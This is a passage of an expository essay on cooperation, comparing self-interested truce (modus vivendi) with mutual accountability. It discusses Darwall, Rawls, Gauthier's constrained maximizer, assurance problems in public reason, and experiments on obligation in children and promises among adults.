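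Darwall credits the argument to Strawson and calls it *Strawson's Point*. *“Freedom and Resentment” and Consequentialism* disputes the attribution, arguing that Strawson held the thesis only with qualifications. It adds that his account of resentment and gratitude might even be useful to *consequentialists*, who judge acts or practices by their results.

Darwall also argues that the idea of an obligation can't be just the idea of a very weighty reason. Two people might agree that morality always most recommends whatever has the best results, such as giving away most of one's income. One thinks that anyone who does less acts wrongly, while the other thinks that people may do less when the best act would demand too great a sacrifice. They agree about which act has the strongest moral reasons behind it but disagree about whether people are to blame for not doing it. If Darwall is right, adding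 more reasons to advice can't by itself turn it into a claim. He traces the distinction between obligations and weighty reasons to Francisco Suárez, who separated law from counsel in the early seventeenth century.

In the main reply, *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, Lott (2015) considers indirect consequentialism, which judges practices by their results and individual acts by the practices. Suppose a village does better if its people hold suppliers to their agreements. An indirect consequentialist would say the villagers are right to set up this practice. Once it exists, the baker blames Tom because Tom broke his agreement without an excuse, and need not think about the results.

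Darwall intends his argument to rule this out too. Lott answers that Darwall confuses being right to establish a practice with having a right to establish it. Good results may not give the villagers any authority, but the indirect consequentialist hasn't claimed they do. Lott tries two ways of strengthening Darwall's argument and finds one more promising, but thinks neither refutes indirect consequentialism.

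Darwall could still ask whether a useful practice gives the baker real authority or only gives people the habit of acting as if he had it. But some authority does seem to arise from useful practices. A football league may appoint referees because matches go better with them. A player can't disprove the referee's authority to send him off by showing that it would spoil the match. The comparison works best for people who agreed to take part, as Tom did. It is less convincing for obligations people have without having joined anything, which Darwall also wants to explain.

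An explanation of why a community practices mutual accountability doesn't settle what its members' reasons are. The practice may exist because it is useful, even to self-interested people, while those who take part in it act on reasons different in kind from self-interest.

### Modus vivendi with moral reasons

Some political philosophers object to the contrast because they think Rawls made modus vivendi look worse than it is by leaving out any moral motive. Rossi (2010), in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy*, quotes John Horton's view that a modus vivendi is "a mix of morality and power". Horton uses the term for any political settlement that preserves peace and security and that the parties generally find acceptable. They may accept it for moral, cultural or practical reasons as well as out of self-interest.

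Part of this disagreement is about words. If people keep a settlement because they think peace is morally important, it is not a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, even if Horton calls it one. But such settlements aren't overlapping consensuses either, so Rawls's two categories don't cover them.

Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, gives German abortion law as an example. Abortion is formally illegal, but a woman can have one in the first three months without punishment if she has gone through compulsory counselling. Liberals who think the decision is entirely private have to accept the time limit and the counselling. Conservatives have to give up a complete ban, which is a larger concession because they think lives are at stake. Neither side believes the law is right. Zanetti argues that it can still be a *moral compromise* if the parties accept it for moral reasons, such as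 social peace, and nobody coerced them. She places moral compromise between Rawls's modus vivendi and consensus. Each side supports the compromise only because the other still wants something else, so it might not survive a large shift in opinion even though the motives behind it are moral.

Other theorists give peace priority over justice in different ways. Fossen (2017), in *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract*, reports that Fabian Wendt thinks political philosophy should accept disagreement about justice. Wendt's ideal is an "ambitious peace" in which every freely formed group can live by its own conscience without outside interference. David McCabe suggested to Fossen that even a modus vivendi requires a limited consensus on justice, because people share institutions and accept their operating principles. Fossen agrees, but points out that people can accept these principles without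 thinking them just.

In *May Joint Commitment Stabilize Modus Vivendi?*, Sala (2015) considers citizens who are only partly loyal to a liberal state. A believer may divide humanity into the saved and the damned and reject the idea that people are free and equal. She may still live peacefully with her neighbours, whom she hopes to save, and support the state's institutions. Sala thinks her support can be stable because her reasons don't depend on the balance of power.

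Sala then asks whether Gilbert's theory of joint commitment could make such an arrangement more stable. If the theory applies to whole societies, citizens who share no moral values may still owe one another compliance. Horton had already objected to using Gilbert's theory in this way. He accepts that someone who stops halfway through a shared walk should explain why, but he thinks this obligation is very weak. If political obligations aren't moral ones, he doesn't see what gives them their force. He bases them on membership of a political community that gives people order and security, though most never chose to belong to it. Sala draws on both views and presents her own proposal as tentative.

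Rossi denies that there is any middle ground between modus vivendi and Rawls's position, at least for those who think that citizens' free consent makes a government legitimate. Rawls restricts the reasons that count in order to protect citizens' freedom and equality. If people can instead appeal to their actual values, the outcome depends on bargaining power, and their agreement loses the moral significance that made it worth seeking. But Vanini (2017) defends a middle position in *Pluralism as It Is, Pluralism as It Should Be*. She asks citizens to be willing to compromise, whatever their reasons, and accepts what she calls "light stability" in return.

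Rossi's objection is about legitimacy, and he doesn't deny that motives can be mixed. He counts an arrangement as a modus vivendi even if only a sizeable minority take part for prudential or illiberal reasons. He contrasts this with Gerald Gaus's definition, under which no party takes part for moral reasons. Each party complies only while it thinks the deal is the best it can get, or that a better one isn't worth the effort.

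Fossen makes a different criticism, that Horton and Wendt need moral standards of the sort they hoped to avoid in order to decide which kinds of peace are good enough. Unlike Hobbes, they don't want to say that people should obey any ruler who keeps them safe. Horton therefore denies that peace kept entirely by tyranny is a modus vivendi, and Wendt also requires freedom of conscience. Fossen concludes that their theory "sits unstably between Rawls and Hobbes".

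He also finds an ambiguity in Horton that bears on accountability. Horton sometimes writes as if a modus vivendi exists only as long as the parties accept it, so a group that withdraws its acceptance simply ends the arrangement. Elsewhere Horton allows that people can disagree about whether there is a modus vivendi at all. The group could then say it was withdrawing because the government had already broken the terms. That complaint makes sense only if the terms were more than something everyone was putting up with for the time being.

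Rulers are a further problem, because they aren't parties to an agreement between social groups. Fossen gives the example of Hosni Mubarak, who told Egyptians in 2011 to choose between chaos and stability, although his own regime was responsible for much of the violence. If citizens value peace above everything, a ruler can use this to silence their complaints. Fossen would prefer citizens to ask of a political order, "what can I live with?"

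Horton, Wendt and the others are right that people can have moral reasons for keeping a settlement they think is unjust. But these reasons need not involve accountability, since Sala's believer could keep the peace for her neighbours' sake without accepting that they are entitled to demand it of her. Her case shows a middle ground between self-interest and Rawls's consensus, but not between having a claim and not having one.

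### Where the difference is one of degree

Self-interest and mutual accountability differ in kind because they respond to different things. The prospect of losing orders stops mattering to Ada when there are no more orders to lose, while the promise stops binding Tom when the baker releases him. But motives vary in strength, and most people act on several at once. Tom may care more about his promise on some Mondays than on others, and he would probably not have made it if the baker had paid badly. Partners can therefore fall anywhere on a continuous range between Ada and Tom, depending on the proportion of each motive.

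Behaviour under changed conditions differs mostly in degree. Both kinds of cooperator defect if the temptation is high enough. In a final round with a cooperative partner, Ada defects if it is above 3, and someone whose guilt takes 3 off the payoff from defecting does so if it is above 6. A patient self-interested partner may resist a higher temptation in an ordinary round than a guilt-prone one does in the last.

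Hiding the breach is more informative, though it doesn't always separate conscience from self-interest. Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish simple guilt, which depends on how much a person lets someone down, from *guilt from blame*, which depends on how much the other person blames him. In their example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob decide separately whether to steal it. If only one of them steals, the thief gets all of it. Cleo sees only that her money is gone. Suppose that for each dollar of Cleo's disappointment, Ann feels guilt equivalent to losing $1.50. If she feels simple guilt, stealing alone gains her $2, but her guilt is equivalent to losing $3, so she doesn't steal. If she minds only being blamed, and Cleo thinks Bob is equally likely to have done it, Ann bears half the blame. Her guilt is then equivalent to losing only $1.50, so she steals. People who feel guilt from blame may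 be quite sensitive to what others think of them and still behave like Hume's knave when nobody can identify them.

The clearest case for a difference in kind is what a breach entitles the other party to. Horton thinks the claim to an explanation from a walking partner is weak, but owing someone a little is different from owing him nothing. Some cases are borderline. If Tom had said only that he would try to come on Monday, it might be unclear whether the baker could complain. But people can be unsure whether a debt exists without thinking that debt is just a strong form of generosity.

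However, the baker may have the same claim on both Ada and Tom, so this difference does not separate them. They differ because only Tom accepts the claim, and even acceptance can be limited to certain matters. Two religious communities in the same town may each accept that, after an attack on a place of worship, the other can demand an explanation and the surrender of the culprits. Yet they may treat every complaint about jobs or schools as mere pressure and yield only when it is strong enough. They are then mutually accountable for violence and have a modus vivendi about everything else.

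## How one kind of cooperation can turn into the other

If the baker can tell that Ada would sell elsewhere in a bad year, he may give all his orders to Tom. Ada would then lose profitable agreements because she is willing to drop an agreement when it becomes unprofitable. So self-interest may give Ada a reason to become more like Tom.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this thought in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Rawls had used principles of rational choice as tools in a theory of justice. Gauthier explained in his lectures *The Incompleat Egoist* that he wanted to do something more ambitious and develop moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice. He thought people need morality only when everyone ends up worse off because each pursues their own gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They would not need it in a perfectly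 competitive market, if one existed.

Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever is best for her, given what others do. A *constrained maximizer* does her part in a joint plan if she expects to gain from it and has reason to think her partners are constrained maximizers too. With anyone else, she behaves like a straightforward maximizer. The two may behave the same way for most of a long relationship, but in a final round only constrained maximizers cooperate. Gauthier added that a rational agent would keep an agreement only if its terms are nearly fair, because someone who accepted any terms better than no cooperation would be easy to exploit.

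Whether the constrained disposition pays depends on how well people can read one another. Gauthier scaled the payoffs so that a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, *u*″ for mutual cooperation, *u*′ for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The calculation uses three probabilities:

- *r* is the chance that a partner is a constrained maximizer.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
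- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for one of her own kind and gets exploited.

All other meetings end in mutual defection. A constrained maximizer can therefore expect

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′,

where the second term is her gain from cooperation and the third is her loss from exploitation. A straightforward maximizer can expect

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

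The constrained maximizer does better if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

If *u*″ is 2/3 and *u*′ is 1/3, the right-hand side becomes 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. In a population divided equally between the two kinds, this is 3, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. For instance, if constrained maximizers cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and are exploited in a fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximizers, they average about 0.41 and straightforward maximizers average 0.40.

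The condition is much harder to meet when constrained maximizers are rare. If they make up a tenth of the population, *p* must be more than 11 times *q*. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, *p* must be more than twice *q*.

If everyone's disposition were perfectly visible, *q* would be 0 and a constrained maximizer would always do better than a straightforward maximizer. If dispositions were invisible and she trusted everyone, *p* and *q* would both be 1 and she would always do worse. Gauthier at first took perfect visibility for granted. After the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed this out, Gauthier assumed instead that people are *translucent*, meaning others can judge their dispositions fairly accurately but not with certainty.

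The argument therefore explains why people join a cooperative group better than it explains how such a group gets started. With *p* at two-thirds and *q* at a fifth, a person does better as a constrained maximizer than as a straightforward one only if constrained maximizers make up more than 43 percent of the population. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, the newcomer can't take the share of constrained maximizers as given.

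### Faking the disposition or dropping it

A straightforward maximizer might do best by pretending to be constrained. Gauthier replies that translucent people can't pretend successfully often enough to make it worthwhile, and that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at spotting pretenders. But pretenders have just as good a reason to get better at pretending, and Gauthier assumed rather than showed that people are translucent enough. Spotting cheats also helps only if others can exclude them. A town can't easily keep tax evaders off its roads, and its honest taxpayers can't withhold their taxes from the evaders alone.

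Suppose Ada sincerely resolves to keep her agreements. The baker sees this and gives her his orders, and then the harvest fails just before he retires. She has already had all the benefit of being disposed to deliver, so it is unclear why she should still deliver. Hobbes's Foole raises the same question, except that Ada's character has already changed.

Gauthier replied that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, and that a disposition is rational if a person can expect to do at least as well with it as with any alternative. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate, and once someone has it, it is rational to act on it with others who share it.

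Critics doubt the second step. Darwall notes that Gauthier goes from claiming that rational agents should accept a theory of conduct to claiming that the theory is correct, and compares this with Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational so that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that what he does while drugged is rational. Perhaps Ada's delivery is also an irrational act that results from a disposition she was right to acquire.

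Parfit's example is a serious problem for Gauthier's claim to have shown that keeping agreements is rational, but less of one for the claim that self-interest could make Ada a more reliable partner. If she has the disposition, she will deliver the flour whether or not doing so is rational. But Gauthier does not explain how she could acquire it. She can hardly just decide to feel bound by her agreements, though she might spend time with honest people or avoid small breaches until keeping her word becomes a habit.

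It is also unclear whether the agent would still be self-interested. Margaret Moore describes Gauthier as starting from a rational agent who takes no interest in the interests of others. If he can show that moral rules further such an agent's interests, he can easily explain why she would follow them. But she would then seem only to have found a better way of serving herself.

Gauthier could reply that self-interest explains why a person became a constrained maximizer but is not her motive each time she keeps an agreement. She no longer works out whether each delivery will benefit her, and she may come to feel guilty when she breaks her word. If so, she has left the modus vivendi, even though self-interest led her to.

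She may still not think she is answerable to the baker. Like Darwall's man who never steps on feet, she could follow her rule about when to keep agreements without accepting that anyone may demand this of her. Self-interest might also lead her to answer complaints seriously, because a partner who does so is easier to recognise as reliable than one who simply turns up. The benefits might lead her to live in a way that makes her believe she owes the baker something, though they couldn't prove that she does.

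Gauthier later changed his view. A review of *Rational Deliberation*, his selected writings, reports that in his more recent essays he rejected the orthodox theory of rational choice, on which a rational person simply maximizes, and wanted to replace it with one based on cooperation and *Pareto-optimality*. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma isn't Pareto-optimal, because both players would do better if both cooperated. On this later view, cooperating is itself rational, so people who cooperate aren't restraining a rational urge to maximize.

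The revision closes the gap between a rational disposition and a rational act, but it makes the argument less persuasive to Ada. The original argument appealed only to her own gain, whereas the new one requires her to accept a different standard of rationality, and she could ask why she should. *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) argues that even after the revisions, Gauthier's contract is further from real circumstances than he supposed, particularly because of what it calls civic defection.

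### Rawls's path from truce to consensus

Rawls described a slower change, which a whole society could go through without anyone intending it. To answer the charge that an overlapping consensus is utopian, he imagined people who accept liberal principles much as Europeans first accepted toleration after the Reformation, reluctantly and as the only alternative to endless civil strife. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he added a middle stage, the *constitutional consensus*, between this modus vivendi and an overlapping consensus.

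In a constitutional consensus, citizens accept democratic procedures and certain political rights, such as the right to vote and freedom of political speech, as more than the terms of a truce. Their agreement is still narrow, covering little beyond these rights and procedures, and shallow, because it doesn't rest on shared ideas about what a society is or what citizens are owed.

Rawls thought people could reach this stage partly because few have a complete system of beliefs. A churchgoer may never have asked whether religious freedom follows from her faith, is merely compatible with it or contradicts it. She can therefore come to value what the constitution does for her and her neighbours before connecting it with her religion. If she later notices a conflict, she may revise her religious views and keep her political ones.

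The institutions also encourage the change. They settle basic rights once and for all, so that these no longer depend on which group is stronger. Rawls thought a group that refuses to settle them shows it is ready to reopen the conflict when its position improves. Liberal institutions also lead citizens to argue from common sense and uncontroversial science, which everyone can check. If people defended their policies with elaborate calculations of total welfare, their opponents would suspect them of rigging the results.

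In time, citizens become used to compromise. They see others deliberately doing their part and begin to trust them, and this trust grows as cooperation continues to succeed. They also discover that people with different religions can live together in peace. Nobody could have known this earlier, when centuries of intolerance seemed to confirm that social order required a shared faith.

Other pressures then widen and deepen the constitutional consensus. A party that wants a majority has to persuade people outside its own church or movement, so it needs reasons they can accept too. Judges need some view of what the constitution is for in order to interpret it. Citizens find that the right to vote does not settle disputes about freedom of conscience, or about the education and income people need to take part in public life. They look for principles that also cover these matters, and so move towards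 a shared conception of justice.

Religious doctrines may change during the transition. Rawls suggested that it is difficult, if not impossible, to believe in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms. But he thought a society could not reach a full overlapping consensus if its rival conceptions of justice favour deeply conflicting economic interests and no constitution can overcome that conflict.

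Rawls called his account a conjecture. It assumes that people are already capable of a sense of justice, and willing to do their part in arrangements they consider fair if others will too. So Rawls explains how people might come to care about institutions they first accepted out of fear, but not how purely self-interested people would acquire a sense of justice.

The growth of trust is also less straightforward than he makes it sound. Prudent people in a modus vivendi also do their part, so each side may credit the other with more good faith than it has. This mistake can be useful if both sides respond by acting in good faith themselves. But the process takes generations, and if power shifts too early, one side may find that it was wrong to trust the other.

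People who complete the process have come close to mutual accountability. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls held that citizens have a moral *duty of civility* to be able to explain to one another how shared political values support the laws they vote for. A believer who once tolerated her neighbours only because she had to would now accept that she owes them such an explanation.

### Why people of good will may still defect

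Even if everyone in a society comes to think like Tom, they may still fail to cooperate. A guilt cost of 3 lowers the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 points to 2, but the players still face an assurance problem. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin 2023) uses the same payoffs for Rawls's citizens. If π is the chance that the partner cooperates, the expected payoff is 3π for cooperating and 2π + (1 − π), or 1 + π, for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when π is 0.5 or more. A player who thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that her partner will cooperate expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so she defects, even though she would cooperate if she were confident that her partner would.

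She also has to consider what her partner expects of her, because he is in the same position and will cooperate only if he thinks she is likely enough to cooperate. His belief about her depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end.

The threshold rises with the harm a defector can do. If a player who cooperates alone loses 2 points instead of ending up with 0, she needs to be 75 percent sure that her partner will cooperate. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025) proves a similar result for players who don't know how much their partners trust them. In the model's symmetric equilibria, each player cooperates only if her belief in her partner's honesty is above a threshold, which rises with the amount she would lose from betrayal.

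In a group, some people need more assurance than others. Imagine ten millers who decide every week whether to deliver at the agreed price. One always delivers, another delivers if at least one other miller did the week before, another if at least two did, and so on up to one who needs all nine others. If nobody is delivering at first, the first miller begins alone, the second joins a week later, and by the tenth week all ten deliver.

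If the miller who needed one other to deliver now needs two, the first miller still delivers, but nobody joins him. Yet if all ten had been delivering from the start, they would have continued. The same people with the same consciences can therefore end up with one miller delivering or with ten, depending on how many deliver at the start.

### Three ways of giving assurance

Philosophers disagree about how citizens with a sense of justice could become confident enough in one another to cooperate. Paul Weithman and Stephen Macedo read Rawls as proposing that citizens gain this confidence through *public reason*, the practice of defending laws with reasons all citizens can share. An official or citizen who defends her policies this way shows the others that she means to keep to the terms everyone has accepted. Because she does it in public, everyone knows that everyone else has heard her.

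Hadfield and Macedo (2012), in *Rational reasonableness*, develop this idea using game theory. They draw on a model of a market in which buyers can deter cheating only by boycotting a cheat together, so they have to agree about what counts as cheating. If one baker complains that a miller's sacks are underweight but the other bakers think the weight is acceptable, the miller has little to fear. In the model, an institution publicly classifies what sellers do, so each buyer knows when the others will join a boycott. Hadfield and Macedo argue that shared public reasons can do the same for citizens who have to enforce their principles together.

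In *When Public Reason Fails Us*, Kogelmann and Stich argue that public reason can't provide this assurance. One difficulty is that it is *cheap talk*, meaning that people lose nothing by saying the right things. In the game above, a player gets 3 or 2 if her partner cooperates and 0 or 1 if he doesn't. She wants him to cooperate whatever she plans to do, so she has a reason to sound sincere even if she means to defect.

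Hédoin describes other objections. Public reason may not be able to settle some questions, such as what a central bank should do, so citizens have to draw on their private convictions. On other questions it supports several answers, and people can choose whichever suits them. Citizens may also mistake an error for bad faith and stop cooperating, which gives others a reason to stop too.

Even a few people without a sense of justice can undermine cooperation among the rest. Suppose that one person in a hundred always defects. Ann is sure that Bob is not such a person, but she thinks he may have heard something that makes him doubt her. If he has, he might defect, so she might defect to protect herself. Bob may have heard nothing and still worry that Ann is reasoning in this way. According to Hédoin, the theorist Chung proved that however small the share of people who always defect, there are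 situations of this kind in which the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

Kogelmann and Stich suggest that citizens could reassure one another through *convergence discourse*, in which they don't need to share reasons. A secular citizen might explain to a Catholic neighbour why Catholics have reason to support a free press. To do this well, she has to learn a good deal about a faith she doesn't hold, and her neighbour can take that effort as a sign that she is sincere. They add that the signal works better in more diverse societies, whereas Rawls regarded diversity as a problem. They don't claim to have shown that convergence discourse is better than public reason in every respect.

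However, a signal that is hard to send does not always identify sincere people. If Tom got a suspicious partner to cooperate, he would move from 1 point to 3, a gain of 2. Ada feels no guilt, so she could exploit the same partner and move from 1 point to 5, a gain of 4. If sending the signal took 3 points from each of them, only Ada would send it. The signal distinguishes Tom from Ada only if it takes less than 2 points from him and more than 4 from her. So it works only if insincere people find it much harder than sincere people do to learn about their neighbours' beliefs, or to argue convincingly from those beliefs. This is plausible for years of patient conversation but less so for a single speech.

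Hédoin's own solution, *community-based reasoning*, depends on what people take for granted about fellow members of a community. Suppose that after the failed harvest the mayor announces in the square that agreements in the town still stand. Tom reasons as follows:

1. He and the other suppliers belong to the same town.
2. He has heard the announcement, so they will have heard it too.
3. He takes it to mean that suppliers will deliver.
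4. As members of the same town, they will take it the same way.
5. They therefore expect him to deliver, as he expects them to, so he does best to deliver.

If everyone reasons like this and knows that the others do, each person can repeat the argument about what the others believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on. Public reasons then become credible, because members of this community act on them.

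Hédoin's proposal explains well how an established community maintains its confidence, but much less well how strangers acquire it. Tom could be wrong about the other suppliers, and the argument assumes that the suppliers already interpret public events in the same way and know that they do. Hédoin accepts that the solution is fragile when unreasonable people are present, and that it moves Rawls's theory towards *communitarianism*, which gives community membership a larger role in political thought. Rawls denied that a democratic society is a community if that means people united by one religion or moral doctrine. Hédoin replies that citizens can still form a political community by sharing a conception of justice.

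So the proposals may suit different stages of Rawls's path. Former enemies have no shared practices, and may need to see each other make sacrifices as evidence of good faith. Their grandchildren may need only a familiar public justification, because all their lives they have seen people keep to such justifications.

### Durability, balance and immunity

A society can have plenty of trust and still be at risk of losing it. Kevin Vallier examined this in *Three Concepts of Political Stability* (2017) with an *agent-based model*, which represents a society as many individual agents who respond to one another. He used it to distinguish three properties that people tend to treat as one:

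- *Durability* is a high level of trust and cooperation among citizens.
- *Balance* is low variation in that level over the short run.
- *Immunity* is the ability to resist disruption by people who don't comply.

If two towns each average 80 percent compliance, but one varies between 78 and 82 percent and the other between 60 and 100, they are equally durable but the first has better balance. A society can have both durability and balance without much immunity, as the ten millers show. In the version where one miller delivers only if two others do, instead of one, all ten can deliver every week for years. But if the miller who delivers regardless of what the others do gives up, the one who needs all nine others stops, then the one who needs eight, and so on until nobody delivers. If the first miller later returns, he delivers alone.

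Vallier's distinctions also help separate motive from assurance. All the millers may care about their agreements, but several of them will act on that concern only if others do too. A society could become more immune by gaining a few more people who cooperate whatever the others do, without the average citizen becoming more conscientious.

### How accountability decays into a truce

Rawls compared the virtues of political cooperation to capital. People build them up slowly, and the virtues weaken unless people keep reaffirming and acting on them. He thought they depend on citizens' experience and knowledge of the past as well as on present institutions, so a society might lose some of them even while its laws stay the same.

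People's behaviour can change before their sense of accountability does. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the baker will keep his side of the agreement. After a few late payments, he lowers his estimate to 40 percent. With a guilt cost of 3, Tom now does better to stop delivering. He still feels as answerable to an honest partner as he did before, but he does not expect to feel guilty about defecting on someone who will probably defect on him.

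Partners who are accountable to each other can often prevent this by asking for an explanation. If the baker says that his own customers paid him late, Tom may raise his estimate again. But excuses, too, are easy to make whether or not they are true, and if Tom hears too many he will stop believing them and have no reason to ask for more. He might then insist on payment in advance, and the baker might start weighing every sack and deducting money for short weight. In some cases, such a penalty can replace the sense of obligation it was meant to support.

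Each precaution is sensible, and together they may make the trade safer. But Tom and the baker now protect themselves instead of complaining and explaining, as they used to. They have begun to see each other as people to predict and manage, which Strawson called the objective attitude. If they keep this up, they may stop thinking that they owe each other answers.

Something similar can happen between political groups. If one group treats a basic right as open to bargaining again, the others have to consider what they would do if they lost it. They may gather allies and resources for a conflict they don't want, and the first group may take this as evidence that they were never sincere. Each group can still support the constitution in public but obey it only as long as breaking it is too risky.

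Outsiders may not notice the change. If the future matters enough to Tom and the baker, self-interest can keep them trading at the same price, with fewer late payments than before. The difference may not show until one of them takes a better offer and is surprised that the other still thinks he should have been told.

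## What experiments with people show

Experimenters can test how partners see each other by offering one of them something better and watching what both do. They have done this with adults, who could break a promise for money, and with three-year-olds, who could leave a shared game for a more exciting one.

### Obligation inside joint activity

Much of the work with children supports Tomasello's (2020) theory of where the sense of obligation comes from. *The moral psychology of obligation* argues that children first feel obliged to people they are doing something with, and later to members of their group in general. In both cases they think of themselves as part of a "we" that may hold each member to a standard.

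Tomasello denies that tit for tat could produce a feeling of obligation. He argues that someone who receives a favour may be grateful and return it, but will feel that she owes something only if the person who helped her thinks he has a claim and she accepts it as legitimate. He notes that young children who take turns sharing typically don't apologise or make excuses when they fail to return a favour. This is fairly weak evidence, since a child of that age may have many reasons for not apologising. Even if he is right about what people feel, tit for tat could still keep them cooperating.

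Tomasello's explanation is that early humans had to find food together or starve. They chose their partners carefully, which he calls *partner choice*, and anyone known as a bad partner might be left without one. They also protested when a partner behaved badly, which gave the offender a chance to improve before they gave up on him. Tomasello calls this *partner control* and traces the sense of obligation to it. In his account, people first cooperate for a reason much like Ada's, that a person without partners does badly. They come to judge themselves by the standards they share with their partners, and feel guilty when they fall short even if they lose nothing by it.

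Some groups of chimpanzees hunt monkeys together, which makes them a useful comparison with people. Tomasello thinks they use one another as tools. He says they don't reproach a partner who hunts badly, make excuses for their own mistakes or feel bound to divide the meat fairly.

### Leaving, protesting and sharing

In an experiment by Gräfenhain and colleagues, an adult suggested playing a game together, and the child agreed. Someone then lured the child away with a more enjoyable game. Most three-year-olds acknowledged that they were leaving. Some asked permission or said sorry, some announced that they were going, and others hesitated and looked anxiously at the adult. Two-year-olds did not, and neither did children who had been playing with the adult without first agreeing to.

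Kachel and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the child's partner left. If he asked permission or gave notice, the child let him go without protest and waited longer for him to come back than if he simply walked off. The child lost a playmate either way, so she seems to have cared about how he left as well as about losing him.

Children also protest when a partner who has agreed to do something doesn't do his part, but not when he fails because he doesn't know what to do. They treat ignorance as an excuse, as Strawson said adults do. When they protest, they tend to state a rule, such as "One must pull on the rope," instead of a wish. Agreements affect their own conduct too. After two three-year-olds had agreed to do a task together, experimenters offered one of them a better reward that only she would get. She resisted it more often than children who had just been playing side by side.

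Three-year-olds share rewards more readily when they have worked together to get them. When free to share what they have, they give away about one item in four. Hamann and colleagues had pairs of three-year-olds pull in rewards together and arranged for one child to end up with more by luck. The lucky child handed over the extra about three-quarters of the time, but almost never did so when the two had not worked together. In a similar experiment, chimpanzees let a partner take food equally often whether or not the two had worked together. In another experiment, where the food lay in a single pile, the dominant chimpanzee usually took all of it, and over repeated trials the pair stopped cooperating.

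Affection for the partner doesn't explain these results well. A child who had become fonder of her partner might give away more than half, but the lucky children gave only enough to make the shares equal. Five-year-olds will accept a smaller share than the others without complaint if the group agreed beforehand to decide the shares by rolling a die. Fondness also doesn't clearly explain why a child would ask permission to leave.

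An adult proposed many of these agreements, so a child who kept to one may have been obeying the adult rather than honoring a commitment to her partner. Studies of older children help address this problem. By about five, children can agree on rules for a new game with no adult in charge, and then enforce them on newcomers. They protest if someone breaks a rule he has agreed to, but not if someone who never agreed does the same thing.

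An agreement also leads the partner to expect something, so a child who stays may think she owes it to him or may just dislike disappointing him, and these studies can't distinguish the two motives. The comparison with chimpanzees is also limited because nobody can ask a chimpanzee to agree to a plan in words. The sharing studies compare what each species does after working together, so they don't show how an ape would treat an agreement if it could make one. Researchers who watched chimpanzees and bonobos groom and play, without interfering, found that both species often resumed an interrupted session with the same partner in the same place, and took this as a sign of something like joint commitment.

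Tomasello acknowledges that his account can't be considered valid for the whole species while the rich evidence comes only from children in Western, educated, industrialised societies. Children from different cultures share in similar ways when very young and diverge in middle childhood, as his theory predicts. But there is very little cross-cultural evidence about children under three, and differences between cultures at that age would count against his theory.

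### Obligations to people outside the "we"

In the first of 32 commentaries published with the article, the psychologists Rajen Anderson, Benjamin Ruisch and David Pizarro object that Tomasello treats obligations to act, such as helping someone in need, like prohibitions, such as the one against hurting people. Adults regard prohibitions as stricter and more a matter of duty. They blame people heavily for breaking a prohibition, but praise helping and give less attention to a failure to help. Children already find a "do" harder to follow than a "don't" at 14 months, well before the age at which Tomasello thinks they learn the norms of their group.

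This objection has some force because most of his evidence is about doing one's part by staying, waiting, pulling the rope or sharing the sweets. The commentators allow that he might explain the difference, for instance if prohibitions involve a stronger sense of "we". But someone can owe it to a stranger not to push him off a bridge even if the two have never done anything together.

Tomasello would say the stranger belongs to the same moral community. He thinks people can feel sympathy for outsiders but have obligations only within the community, which for early humans was the tribe. In an experiment by Rhodes, three- and four-year-olds heard about two invented groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children expected members of a group not to harm one another, and thought it less bad for them to harm the other group. They didn't expect members to help their own group more, so the difference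 was not just about being nicer to friends.

However, some other evidence Tomasello cites fits his account less well. Preschool children enforce mere conventions, such as how to play a game, only on members of their own group. But when someone harms a member of their group, they protest whether or not the offender belongs to it. He suggests they do so because harm threatens the group. If so, children hold outsiders to a standard without sharing a "we" with them, and protest alone doesn't show that the two sides see themselves as partners.

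Other commentators raised the case of caregiving. A mother owes her newborn food and protection although they have never worked together and the baby can't agree to anything. Many people would think she owed this to the baby even if the norms of her community didn't require it. The experiments are good evidence that working together is one source of the sense of obligation, and perhaps the earliest, but they don't establish that it is the only one.

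### A promise and the expectations it creates

Economists have studied promises between adults to try to separate obligation from the wish not to disappoint people. Charness and Dufwenberg started this line of work with *Promises and Partnership* (2006), in which they randomly and anonymously paired 460 participants in California. One partner (Ann) could end the game at once, which gave them $5 each, or let the other (Bob) make the next move. Bob could then take $14 and leave Ann with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave him $10, and gave Ann $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case she got nothing. So if Ann ended up with nothing, she couldn't tell whether Bob had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

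They played only once, and a selfish Bob would keep the $14 whatever he had said. But when the Bobs could first send a written message, 67 percent of them chose to roll, compared with 44 percent when there were no messages. When ending the game paid each player $7 instead of $5, the figures were 49 and 25 percent. Messages from Ann to Bob made no significant difference. Among the Bobs who could write, 79 percent of those who promised to roll chose to do so, compared with 33 percent of those who made no promise.

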